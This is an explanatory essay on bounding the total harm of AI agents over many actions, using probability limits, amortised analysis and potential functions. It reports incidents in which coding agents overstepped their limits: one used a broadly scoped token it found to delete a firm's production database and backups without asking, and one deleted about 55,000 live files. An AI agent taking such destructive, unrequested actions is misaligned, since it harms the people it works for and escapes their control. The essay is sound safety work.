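# Bounding the cumulative harm of AI agents over long sequences of actions

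## Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling other programs over a network, or messaging other agents. Anthropic's study of how people use its models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses much the same definition. An agent may take thousands of actions. Most do almost no damage, but a few can do a great deal, such as deleting a company's records or paying the wrong account. Bounding an agent's cumulative harm means showing that the total damage from its actions stays below a limit, however long it runs. A certificate is a proof or statistical argument, with stated assumptions, that the total harm or its probability stays below such a limit. The methods come from the analysis of algorithms, probability theory, statistics, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine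 learning in which a system learns from the rewards it receives for its actions.

Many safeguards assess one action at a time. For example, a filter may block a command if its expected damage, or its chance of causing a disaster, is above some small figure. This does not limit the total damage. If each action may cause one euro of damage, 10,000 actions may cause 10,000 euros of damage, and there is no limit for an agent that never stops. The chance of at least one disaster can also grow with the number of actions, even if each action's chance is small.

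### Actions, history and policy

An action is one step by which an agent can affect something outside itself. For a software agent, this is usually one tool call, such as a database command or a payment. The history is everything the agent and its overseers have observed before the next action, including earlier actions and their outcomes. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) represent a robot's history as an alternating list of states and actions, ending with the state in which the robot must choose its next action.

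A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses policies that depend only on the current state, which is enough if the state contains everything that matters. For an agent built on a language model, letting the policy depend on the whole history is safer, because the contents of a disk do not show which instructions the agent read an hour ago.

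Write h_t for the harm of action number t, a number that is zero or more. After T actions the total harm is

H_T = h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T.

Because no term is negative, H_T never decreases. If the total is below the limit at action 10,000, it was also below the limit at every earlier action.

### What the sum adds up

An action harms somebody only in comparison with something else, so every h_t depends on a baseline. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) assign each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person affected, and set a default utility that this person could reasonably expect. The harm of an action is how far the utility of the actual outcome falls below either the default or the utility that another available action would have brought, whichever is lower. The harm is zero if it does not fall below that level or if the action did not cause the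 outcome. In their example, a waiter can expect a tip of 20 dollars on a bill of 100. A guest who has only 5 dollars in cash and leaves 1 dollar harms the waiter by 4 dollars, not 19, because 5 dollars was the most she could have left.

Changing the default can reverse which of two actions counts as more harmful. Beckers and colleagues compare a drug that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) with an operation that cures the patient (utility 1) but has a small probability p of killing them (utility 0). If the default is full health, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of p, so the operation does less. If the patient has lived with the drug for years and the default is 0.5, the drug does no harm and the operation has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the drug does less. Taking inaction as the default also has a drawback, since Beckers and colleagues point out that a doctor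 who treats nobody then harms nobody. By the same rule, an agent that watches a factory's alarms and ignores all of them would have a total harm of zero.

For software, the practical baseline for measuring harm is often either the system as it was before the action or the system as the user wanted it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 case, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A coding agent clearing out a test environment followed 614 links to a developer's live files and deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were due for deletion anyway. The harm is all 55,550 files if measured against the disk as it was before, but 48,218 if measured against the user's instructions.

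Whoever writes a certificate has to set the baseline before the run and count each loss once, against the action that caused it. Comparing every later action with the disk's state at the start of the run would count a single deleted file as new harm each time.

Adding harms also requires a common unit. Money works well enough for refunds, lost working hours and the cost of rebuilding a server, but badly for adding up harms to different people. Beckers and colleagues note that a plain sum treats one person's unit of harm as equal to anyone else's. They discuss a consequence that the philosopher Norcross drew out, which is that if a moderate headache counts for anything, some number of headaches outweighs a premature death. A sum also doesn't show who bears the harm. A policy that hurts 1,000 people out of 100,000 has the same total whether the 1,000 were picked by chance or all belong to one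 poor minority. Beckers and colleagues propose keeping the sum but adding a fixed penalty whenever a group on a predefined list suffers much more than the average. For a certificate, it is simpler to keep several totals, say one in euros and one for injuries, each with its own limit. The mathematics usually still works. Mestres and colleagues state their results for one constraint but note that they extend to several.

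The total does not subtract later benefits from harm. Suppose an agent saves its owner 200 euros a day but, once in 10,000 days, destroys someone else's property worth 1 million euros. Its savings exceed the loss by about 1 million euros, so it would pass a limit on net harm, even though the person who lost the property receives none of the savings. Under such a limit, 5,000 days of savings, or nearly 14 years, would offset one such loss. Beckers and colleagues give a related example of a healthy man whose organs could save five patients. A sum of utilities favours taking the organs. If the default is that everyone continues in their present state of health, taking them harms the man, and leaving him alone harms nobody. They also set separate thresholds for harm and benefit, with a neutral range in between. For a child's birthday present, that range is the 15 to 20 dollars people expect.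 Wachi and colleagues keep the cost of every step between 0 and 1 and note that their theorems depend on costs not being negative.

Repairs are a harder case because restoring a backup does reduce a loss. An action's harm can then be measured by its residual loss, which is what remains after every available reversal. But an attempted repair is also an action with its own h_t. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, after a block of the agent's code had failed with some of its changes already in place. Of 143 such failures with a clear outcome, 30 led to a recovery that caused harm still present at the end of the run. The rate is 24.6% after weighting for how they drew the sample. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something that had already taken effect. The rest deleted user data or made a new mistake,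 such as ordering the wrong product.

### How small risks compound

Call a harm a catastrophe if nobody can repair it. Suppose every action has the same probability p of causing one, independently of the others. A single action goes well with probability 1 − p, all T of them go well with probability (1 − p)^T, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If each action independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in T actions is 1 − (1 − p)^T. For any p above zero, this chance tends to 1 as T grows. With p = 0.1%, it is 9.5% after 100 actions, passes 50% at about 693, and reaches 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. To keep it at 1% over 1,000 actions, p would have to be about 0.001%, and even then it would reach 63% after 100,000 actions.

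People tend to treat such risks as zero. Beckers and colleagues assume a risk of one fatal accident per million car trips at the speed limit and half that at a lower speed, and note that most drivers still want the faster car. That preference is easy to understand for a single trip, but a manufacturer whose cars make 5 million trips at the speed limit should expect five fatal accidents, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

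Independence is a strong assumption for an agent because one failure often makes the next more likely, as in the botched recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov counted. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption by using, for each step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these chances is exactly the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, however the steps depend on one another. The formula above then holds as long as p is the risk of an action given that nothing has gone wrong so far.

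An unconditional p is much less useful. If 1,000 actions each have a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, judged before the run starts, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole run can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if a single hidden flaw makes either all of them fail or none, and 100% if exactly one is bound to fail and only its position is random. A test of isolated actions would give the same result for both agents. Certificates that divide a probability of catastrophe among actions therefore need conditional validity, which means that the figure for each action must hold given the entire history before it.

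To limit the total risk over an endless run, the risk of each action must shrink fast enough. Let p_t be the risk of action t given no earlier catastrophe. The chance of any catastrophe is at most p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + …, and over an endless run it stays below 1 only if this sum is finite. The sum can be infinite even if the risks fall towards zero. If p_t = 0.01/t, the thousandth action has a risk of only one in 100,000, but the sum grows without limit. The chance of catastrophe is 7.2% after 1,000 actions and 13.4% after a million, and it approaches 1 as the run continues. If p_t = 0.01/t², the sum never exceeds 1.65%, so neither does the chance of catastrophe, however long the agent runs.

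Plaut and colleagues similarly distinguish between an average and a total. The usual aim in online learning, where a system improves as it goes along, is for the average loss per step to tend to zero. An agent whose risk at step t is 0.01/t meets that aim but is still certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues instead require the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach that of a mentor it can consult.

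The same arithmetic applies to safety proofs. Mestres and colleagues improve a robot's policy in K rounds. Their bound on how far the policy can overstep its safety constraint holds through all K rounds with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure probability they set for one round. With δ = 0.1% and 1,000 rounds, the guaranteed probability is zero. A smaller δ fixes this and needs relatively few extra trial runs, because the number of runs per round grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering δ from 1% to 0.001% little more than doubles the number of runs.

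### Four kinds of limit

"Total harm stays below a limit" can mean several different things. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven ways in which researchers write safety constraints, and *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds constraints on the average cost. Four kinds matter most for a long-running agent:

- A path limit: H_T stays at or below B in every run that can occur. Mathematicians write "almost surely", or with probability 1.
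- An expectation limit: the mean of H_T over all possible runs is at most B.
- A catastrophe limit: the probability of one or more catastrophes during the run is at most δ.
- A rate limit: harm per unit of time, such as euros per day, is at most r on average.

Suppose an agent costs its owner 1 million euros on a bad day and 1 euro on any other day. Each day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, regardless of what happened on earlier days. The mean cost is 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or about 101 euros a day. Bad days account for 100 of those euros, even though the owner will probably not have one in a given year. The table applies one limit of each kind to this agent.

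| Limit | One year | 10,000 days | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path: total never above €500,000 | fails, since one bad day is enough | fails | fails |
| Expectation: mean total at most €50,000 | passes (€36,865) | fails (€1.01 million) | fails (no upper bound) |
| Catastrophe: at most a 5% chance of a bad day | passes (3.6%) | fails (63%) | fails (certain) |
| Rate: at most €110 a day on average | passes (€101) | passes (€101) | passes (€101) |

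Small changes to the agent change which limits it meets. If the bad day comes on day 10,000 in every run, the total over 10,000 days is always 1,009,999 euros. The agent then meets a path limit of 1.01 million euros but fails any catastrophe limit below 100%. If no bad day ever comes and the agent costs 1 euro a day forever, it meets a catastrophe limit of zero and a rate limit of 1 euro a day, but its total eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

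A path limit of B is also an expectation limit of B. An expectation limit also bounds the probability of a large total. Because harm is never negative, Markov's inequality applies, and the chance that the total reaches L is at most the mean total divided by L. For the example agent over one year, this bound is 36,865 divided by 1,000,000, or 3.7%, which is close to the true 3.6%. Over 10,000 days the bound is more than 100%, which is useless, while the true chance is 63%. Wachi and colleagues similarly note that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states.

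A limit on the probability of catastrophe does not limit expected harm, because the chance of a bad day can be 3.6% whether that day costs a million euros or a billion. Mestres and colleagues make the general point that, with a suitable cost, a limit on expected cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of any violation, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how far a single run can exceed an expectation limit. When expected damage is limited to c, the best policy makes the damaging move, left, with probability c/(1 + c), and its mean damage is exactly c. If each left move does one unit of damage and the run ends at the first move the other way, then with c = 5 about one run in three does more than 5 units. The best policy under a path limit of 5 does 5 units every time. An insurer that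 covers thousands of unrelated agents might accept the expectation limit, since its yearly bill will stay near the mean. A firm that one bad run would bankrupt has reason to want the path limit, or at least a strict catastrophe limit.

The published definitions do not always bound the total harm of an agent that runs indefinitely. Wachi and colleagues follow the common practice of discounting future harm, multiplying the harm of step t by γ^t, with γ below 1, which is convenient for training. But with γ = 0.99, one unit of harm at every step forever has a discounted total of only 100, while the real total has no bound. They also list limits on single steps, under which the mean harm of step t may not exceed a threshold ξ_t. The mean total is then at most the sum of the thresholds. If the threshold is the same at every step, this bound grows as long as the agent runs. The thresholds give a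 finite bound for all time only if, like the risks p_t above, they have a finite sum.

### How uneven the harm of real agents is

Deployment data suggest that real agents resemble the one in the example in some ways. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had its model Claude classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way.

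The 0.8% counts calls that could cause lasting harm, whether or not they did. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which usually matters little. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The researchers also had to judge each call in isolation, so they could not see whether several reversible calls together had an irreversible effect. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, so the data may overstate the risk. It may also understate the risk, since Anthropic warns that a low average can hide a few dangerous deployments and that Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none.

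Human checks also become less common as the work gets longer and harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, and said one likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. New users of its coding agent let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was above 40%, although experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These figures cover late 2025 and early 2026.

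Meanwhile, agents are getting more tools that can modify files, emails or other systems, rather than only read or analyse data. Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage* reports on a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The share that could make such changes rose from 27% to 65%, and most of these were for medium-stakes tasks. AISI also counted the published servers through which agents can make payments. There were 46 in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, concentrated in cryptocurrency, where transactions may be impossible to reverse. Both figures measure which tools are available, not how often agents use the dangerous ones.

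A harmful action can come in the middle of ordinary work. In the case that TechRadar reported, ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly, and the last one destroyed the live files in less than two minutes. A better documented incident occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call. The founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent was working on a routine task and decided by itself to fix a problem by deleting the database. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent did not ask for confirmation. The outage lasted 30 hours.

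*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for the hosting company Railway, traces the call step by step. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for everything in the customer's account, far more than the task required. It used the token to send a correctly authenticated request to delete a storage volume, and Railway's programming interface carried out the request as it would have for any deployment script. The interface deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo it, whereas a person deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision.

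Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that the company had restored the deleted files, apparently in full. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and it said the customer's own backups had only looked unavailable. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April through the same kind of call, though nothing in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, suggests that an AI agent was involved. In that thread, a Railway employee described the call as an "immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". The harm h_t of the same command thus ranged from a day or so of disruption to the loss of everything on the volume, depending on which backups existed and whether someone at the host looked for them. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on every deletion through the programming interface, so an owner now has two days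 to undo the same command from an agent.

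## Amortised analysis, which spreads rare large harms over many cheap actions

Amortised analysis, which Robert Tarjan set out for the running time of programs, bounds the total time of a sequence of operations by spreading the time taken by the few slow ones over the many fast ones. It works when an operation can be slow only after fast ones have created the conditions for it. Many harmful actions by agents are like this. For example, sending a newsletter does little damage unless earlier steps have put wrong prices or private data into it.

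Tarjan's *Amortized Computational Complexity* (1985) gives two reasons for using amortised analysis. Adding up the worst case of every operation can be far too pessimistic, because one expensive operation often uses up what the next would need to be expensive too. Averaging over random inputs can also give the wrong answer, because real inputs may not follow the assumed probabilities. An amortised bound assumes no probabilities and holds for the worst possible sequence of operations.

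### Three ways to count the same steps

Tarjan's first example is a stack, a pile of items from which a program can take only the top one. Each operation removes zero or more items and then adds one, and each removal or addition takes one step. The stack starts empty. If the first 999 of 1,000 operations remove nothing, the last can take 1,000 steps. All 1,000 operations together take at most 1,999 steps, but multiplying the worst case for one operation by 1,000 gives a limit of a million.

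Cormen, Leiserson and Rivest's textbook chapter *Amortized Analysis* distinguishes three methods, and each gives a limit of 2,000 steps here.

The aggregate method counts steps over the whole sequence. The program adds 1,000 items and can remove each at most once, so it takes at most 2,000 steps.

The accounting method charges every operation a set number of credits, each of which covers one step. Two credits per operation are enough for the stack. One covers adding the new item, and the other is stored with that item to cover its removal. The credits cannot run out because every item on the stack has one stored with it.

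The potential method assigns a number, the potential, to the state as a whole. For the stack, the potential is the number of items it holds. An operation that removes k items and adds one takes k + 1 steps and changes the potential by 1 − k. The steps plus the change in potential come to 2, whatever k is.

Tarjan described the accounting method as a banker's view and the potential method as a physicist's view, which he credited to Daniel Sleator. He called the two entirely equivalent. For an agent, the potential method is usually the most practical because it lets one check each kind of action by itself. The aggregate method needs a separate argument about whole runs, and the accounting method needs an object to hold each credit.

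### The telescoping sum

Let s_0 be the state at the start, s_t the state after action t, and Φ(s) the potential of state s, a number that is never negative. The amortised charge of an action is its harm plus the change in potential that it causes. Suppose every action's charge has a known limit a_t:

h_t + Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1}) ≤ a_t.

Now add these inequalities for actions 1 to T. The harms add up to H_T. Among the potentials, Φ(s_1) appears once with a plus sign, from action 1, and once with a minus sign, from action 2, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. What remains is

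H_T + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) ≤ a_1 + a_2 + … + a_T.

Since Φ(s_T) is at least zero, leaving it out can only make the left side smaller. Therefore

H_T ≤ Φ(s_0) + a_1 + a_2 + … + a_T.

The total harm is at most the starting potential plus the sum of the limits on the charges. A very harmful action can have a small charge only if it greatly lowers the potential. As *A cost-aware logical framework* (2021) explains for running time, such drops cannot happen too often when the potential cannot go below zero.

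Tarjan defined the charge as exactly the cost plus the change in potential. *Potential Functions as Types* (Grodin, Chu and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the charge be at least that sum. The inequality suits harm better because nobody knows exactly how much harm an action does, and an upper estimate is enough.

The argument holds for every T, so it also covers a run that never ends. If the total harm is at most B after every finite number of actions, it never exceeds B. *Amortized Analysis via Coinduction* (Grodin and Harper, 2023) gives a version of amortised analysis that describes a data structure by what its next operation can do, without assuming a last operation. The paper proves this version equivalent to the usual one for finite sequences.

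### Record changes and synchronisation

Suppose an agent edits customer records in a draft copy of a company's database. Each change immediately does 1 euro of harm in staff time. It also adds 4 euros of exposure, the cost of putting things right if the change reaches customers unreviewed. A synchronisation copies all pending changes to the live system and turns their exposure into harm. A review corrects the pending changes, which clears their exposure and does no harm.

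Let n be the number of changes since the last review or synchronisation, and let Φ = 4n. The charges are then as follows.

| Action | Harm (€) | Change in potential (€) | Amortised charge (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record change | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| Synchronisation of n changes | 4n | −4n | 0 |
| Review of n changes | 0 | −4n | −4n |

Each action's charge is at most 5 euros, so if the agent starts with no pending changes, 1,000 actions in any order do at most 5,000 euros of harm. This bound is nearly exact, because the worst sequence, 999 changes followed by one synchronisation, does 999 + 3,996 = 4,995 euros of harm. Multiplying the harm of the worst single action, that last synchronisation, by 1,000 gives a bound of about 4 million euros.

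The limit also depends on the starting state. If the agent takes over a draft with 300 unreviewed changes, Φ(s_0) is 1,200 euros and the limit for 1,000 actions rises to 6,200 euros.

How useful the bound is depends on the choice of potential. With Φ = 10n, the proof still works, but each change has a charge of 11 euros and the limit is 11,000 euros. With Φ = 3n, a synchronisation does 4n euros of harm and lowers the potential by only 3n, so its charge is n euros, which can be as large as the backlog. In general, the smallest potential that works for given limits a_t is, in each state, the most by which future harm from that state could exceed the sum of future limits. In the example this is 4n. Nobody can list every possible future for a real agent, so a designer has to find a simpler quantity that is at least as large.

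The 5,000 euros also cover exposure that has not yet turned into harm, because the telescoped inequality limits the sum H_T + Φ(s_T). After 1,000 changes and no synchronisation, the harm so far is 1,000 euros and the other 4,000 euros are still exposure. A firm that counted only the harm so far would underestimate the agent's risk by a factor of five.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in an audit of four weeks of work by a real agent, an online retailer's marketing assistant. Only 8% of workflows had an outcome that violated company policy. But the paper's measure of residual risk, which also counts actions that would violate policy given what earlier steps had done, was 61%. In one workflow, earlier steps had put internal prices into a draft email campaign, and a routine synchronisation would then have sent the draft to an outside marketing platform.

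Tarjan's method was made to analyse the computing resources that algorithms use, and the record example adapts it to harm. No published work seems to apply amortised analysis by name to the harm of AI agents. The closest is *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), which proposes insuring agents one action at a time. Before each action with outside effects, the agent pays a toll. A potential function assigns a number to the agent's cumulative exposure, and the toll is the amount by which the action raises that number. When the tolls are added up, the intermediate values cancel, so the total depends only on the exposure at the start and at the end.

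This prevents an agent from paying less by splitting a large action into small ones. Suppose the exposure E is the total an agent has transferred, in euros, and the potential is E²/10,000. A single transfer of 1,000 euros has a toll of 100 euros. If the agent makes ten transfers of 100 euros instead, the first has a toll of 1 euro and the last a toll of 19 euros, and the ten tolls still add up to 100 euros. A system that ignored earlier transfers when pricing each one would charge only 10 euros in total.

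Chen's theorem is about tolls and does not by itself limit harm. In the record example, a synchronisation lowers the potential, and that drop offsets the harm in the amortised total. But in Chen's scheme exposure only accumulates, and how well the tolls match the real risk depends on a calibration that Chen leaves to a companion paper.

### A steady charge limits the rate of harm, not the total

The limit in the record example grows by 5 euros with every action, reaching 50,000 euros after 10,000 actions and 5 million after a million. *Amortized Analysis via Coalgebra* (2024) gives the general rule that if every operation has the same amortised cost k, then n operations cost kn. This is a good result for a data structure, since a program that does more work may take more time, but when applied to harm it limits only the rate at which harm accumulates. If a firm can survive a loss of at most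 20,000 euros, the bound guarantees that its losses stay survivable only for the first 4,000 actions.

For an endless run to have a fixed ceiling, the limits a_t must have a finite sum. As with the probabilities of catastrophe, shrinking towards zero isn't enough. Limits of 5/t² euros shrink fast enough, because their sum stays below 8.23 euros. But an agent that does the same work every day can rarely meet limits like these. By the thousandth action, the limit is 0.0005 cents, so from then on the agent would have to do almost no harm and store almost no exposure.

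The simplest way to get a ceiling on total harm is to have no positive charges. If every a_t is zero or less, the bound becomes H_T ≤ Φ(s_0), so the starting potential is the ceiling. All harm must then come out of a store that no action can refill. For example, suppose the only harm an agent can do is waste the money on a prepaid card that holds 500 euros. Each wasted euro lowers the balance by one, so the charge is zero and the total harm can never exceed 500 euros. If the owner adds 100 euros a month, these top-ups are positive charges, and the guarantee again limits only the rate of harm.

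The record example can have a ceiling too. Suppose the database lets the agent make only 1,000 changes in its lifetime, and r is the number it has left. Let the potential be 4n + 5r. A change does 1 euro of harm, adds 4 euros of exposure and removes 5 euros of remaining permission, so its charge is zero. The charge for a synchronisation is still zero, and for a review it is zero or less. The starting potential is 5,000 euros, which is now the ceiling on total harm however long the agent runs and however often it synchronises or reviews.

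### The premises

The bound depends on four premises:

1. The potential is never negative.
2. The inequality holds in every state the agent can reach and for every input it can receive.
3. There is one history, so the agent can spend stored credit only once.
4. The measured potential is correct.

A negative potential is a debt, and allowing it lets the total harm exceed the sum of the limits on the charges. Suppose an agent's first action does 400 euros of harm, each later one does 1 euro, and every charge is limited to 5 euros. All the inequalities hold if the potential falls from zero to −395 after the first action and rises by 4 with each later one. After ten actions, the harm is 409 euros, but the sum of the limits is only 50. The potential first becomes positive after action 100, when the harm is 499 euros and the sum of the limits is 500.

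Tarjan allows such borrowing if later operations repay it by the end of the sequence, and points out that until then the actual cost can exceed the sum of the charges by the amount borrowed. This may not matter for a program that starts slowly and finishes on time, but the firm may be bankrupt by the tenth action, and if somebody stops the agent there, nothing repays the debt. A potential that goes negative is still usable if it has a known floor. If it never falls below −395, adding 395 to every potential makes them all non-negative and raises the bound by 395 euros. *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (2022) also requires the potential to start at zero, but this is only a convenience, since any starting value can be added to the bound.

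The second premise fails if the agent has even one action that the proof left out. Suppose the record system gains a bulk import that can change 500 records in a single call. That call does 500 euros of harm and stores 2,000 euros of exposure, so its charge is 2,500 euros instead of 5. A run of 999 imports and one synchronisation does about 2.5 million euros of harm. In a similar exercise in the textbook chapter, the bound for stacks no longer holds when one operation can add many items at once. For the records, charging 5 euros per changed record instead of per action restores the proof, but the limit then depends on the number of records.

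Another of the chapter's exercises shows that adding an operation that is harmless by itself can break the bound. A binary counter stores a number as a row of ones and zeros, and the cost of an operation is the number of digits it changes. If the counter can only go up, and the potential is the number of ones, every step has an amortised cost of at most 2. Adding one to an eight-digit counter at 127 (01111111) gives 10000000 and changes all eight digits. If the counter can also go down, subtracting one changes all eight back. Alternating between the two makes 8,000 digit changes in 1,000 operations, while the bound for a counter that only goes up would be 2,007. Similarly, giving an agent an undo button may invalidate a certificate that was correct without it.

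The inequality must also hold for unusual inputs. A typing error in a customer's street name may well cost no more than 4 euros to fix, but one in a bank account number could cost thousands. An opponent who can choose the inputs will look for such cases. If chance affects the harm, the inequality must hold for every possible outcome, unless a limit on the average is enough.

A computer can check that a proof about a data structure misses no case. Nipkow and Brinkop (2019), in *Amortized Complexity Verified*, proved amortised bounds for several data structures in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Grodin and colleagues checked their central theorems in a similar system, Cubical Agda. These checks were possible because the code defines every operation exactly. When an agent sends emails and uses other companies' services, its surroundings are seldom defined that exactly,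 so a checked proof about the agent is only as good as the model of those surroundings.

The proof needs a single history because it uses each stored credit only once. *Persistent Amortised Analysis, Operationally* (2026) discusses why the traditional method fails for persistent data, where a program can go back to an old version. A program could keep the counter at 127 and add one to that version 1,000 times. Every addition would change eight digits, but the old version holds only seven credits, enough for one addition. In Grodin and colleagues' terms, a program may waste credits but may not duplicate them. Restoring or copying an agent's state can duplicate them.

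Measuring the potential is a much bigger problem for harm than for running time. Tarjan stressed that credits are only an accounting device and don't appear in the program itself. Likewise, if the bound of 5 euros per record change is right, it holds even if nobody counts the pending changes. But someone has to estimate the 4 euros of exposure, and if the true figure is 40, the worst run of 1,000 actions costs 40,959 euros, more than eight times the certified limit. Anyone who wants to know the starting potential, or to use the potential to decide what the agent may do next, also has to measure it in the running system.

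Cong and colleagues tested how well automated checks can do this. They wrote 100 workflows in which the last action looks routine but violates a policy because of earlier steps. For example, an agent fills a form with customers' identities and purchase histories, then submits it to a marketing partner. A language model given only the last action detected 9% of the violations. It detected 96% when it was also given the earlier steps and had to work out the resulting state. A safeguard that applied rules to the earlier steps without working out the state left 92% of the violations in place. The researchers designed the workflows to look harmless at the last step, so the gap between the model's two detection rates may be smaller in ordinary work. In the retailer's system, the better check took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost about 0.3 cents per action. Both are low enough to check any action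 with outside effects, but a check that misses 4% of violations cannot support a certificate if one missed case could be ruinous.

Chen sets similar requirements for the exposure figure on which the tolls are based. It must be observable and attributable to the right party, and the system must update it before setting the next action's toll. Opening a new session, relabelling an action or passing it to another agent must not reset the record of relevant circumstances. Chen warns that simple designs fail this last condition by default.

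How much a measurement error matters depends on how the designer treats negative charges. Suppose an agent makes 500 record changes, a reviewer overlooks a tenth of them, and the agent then synchronises. The real harm is 700 euros, with 500 from the changes and 200 from the 50 that the reviewer overlooked. If the designer counts the review as a charge of zero, the limit is 2,500 euros and the certificate still holds despite the error. If the designer takes the full credit of −2,000 euros for the review, the limit is 500 euros, which the real harm exceeds.

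## Potential functions when outcomes are random

An amortised bound has to hold for every possible outcome of an action. This is too strict when an action usually does nothing and occasionally does a lot of harm. Suppose one attempt in 100 does 300 units of harm and nothing in the state shows which attempt it will be. The limit on the charge then has to be about 300 units for every attempt, although the average harm is only 3. A weaker condition is enough to limit the expected total. An action's harm plus the potential after it must, on average, be no more than the potential before it, whatever has happened so far. In symbols,

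E[h_t + Φ(s_t) | history] ≤ Φ(s_{t−1}),

where E[… | history] is the mean over the action's possible outcomes, given everything observed before it. If the condition holds for every action and every history, the expected total harm never exceeds the starting potential:

E[H_T] ≤ Φ(s_0) for every T.

To prove this, let Y_t = H_t + Φ(s_t), the harm so far plus the potential that remains. Before action t, the earlier harm H_{t−1} is already fixed, so

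E[Y_t | history] = H_{t−1} + E[h_t + Φ(s_t) | history] ≤ H_{t−1} + Φ(s_{t−1}) = Y_{t−1}.

Y is therefore a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the history, is never above its present value. Averaging over all histories shows that the mean of Y_T is at most the mean of Y_{T−1}, and so on back to Y_0 = Φ(s_0), so the mean of Y_T is at most Φ(s_0). Since Φ(s_T) is never negative, the mean of H_T is also at most Φ(s_0).

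The bound also covers a run that never ends. Because total harm never decreases, the mean of the eventual total equals the limit of the means E[H_T], by the monotone convergence theorem. *Cost Analysis of Nondeterministic Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument for programs whose costs are never negative.

Like a limit on the probability of catastrophe, this bound must hold conditional on what the opponent can see. If a server is faulty half the time, and attempts do an average of 6 units of harm during a fault and none otherwise, the overall average is 3. But an opponent who can see the fault can send all the work while it lasts, which raises the average to 6.

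### Ten risky jobs

Suppose an agent has to move d customers' data to a new system, one customer at a time. Each attempt to move a customer's data succeeds with probability 3/4 and, whether or not it succeeds, does 300 units of harm with probability 1/100. The agent keeps trying with each customer until an attempt succeeds.

Let the potential be Φ = 4d, where d is the number of jobs left. Each attempt does 3 units of harm on average. It finishes a job with probability 3/4, which lowers the potential by 4, so the potential falls by 3 on average. The expected harm plus the expected next potential is therefore 3 + 4d − 3 = 4d, which equals the present potential. With ten jobs, the expected total harm is at most 40. A direct count agrees, since the agent needs 4/3 attempts per job on average, or about 13.3 attempts in total, and each does 3 units of harm on average.

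By Markov's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 400 is at most 40/400, or 10%, however many attempts the agent makes. The true chance is about 0.8%. Part of the gap arises because each accident does 300 units of harm, so a total that reaches 400 must also reach 600, for which Markov's inequality gives 6.7%. For a total of 300, the bound is nearly exact, at 13.3% against a true chance of 12.5%. These bounds are not path limits, because the agent does at least 300 units of harm in about one run in eight, and much more in a few.

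The bound still holds if an opponent chooses the agent's methods, as long as every method meets the condition. Suppose the agent also has a slower method that finishes a job with probability 1/2 and does 2 units of harm on average. This method meets the condition because it also lowers the potential by 2 on average. The opponent can then switch between the two methods in response to everything that has happened so far without raising the expected total above 40. A method that finishes with probability 1/2 but does 3 units of harm doesn't meet the condition. If the opponent always picks it, each job takes two attempts on average and the expected total is 60, so the potential would have to be 6d.

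If the opponent can make every attempt fail, no multiple of d is a valid potential, because the agent then tries forever and does 3 units of harm per attempt on average. But if the agent is limited to 20 attempts in total, three times the number of attempts left is a valid potential, and the expected harm is at most 60 even if no job ever gets done.

### Ville's inequality

Total harm never falls, so applying Markov's inequality to the eventual total also bounds the probability that harm exceeds the same threshold at any earlier time. Other quantities worth monitoring, such as exposure that has not yet turned into harm or the sum Y_t, can rise and fall.

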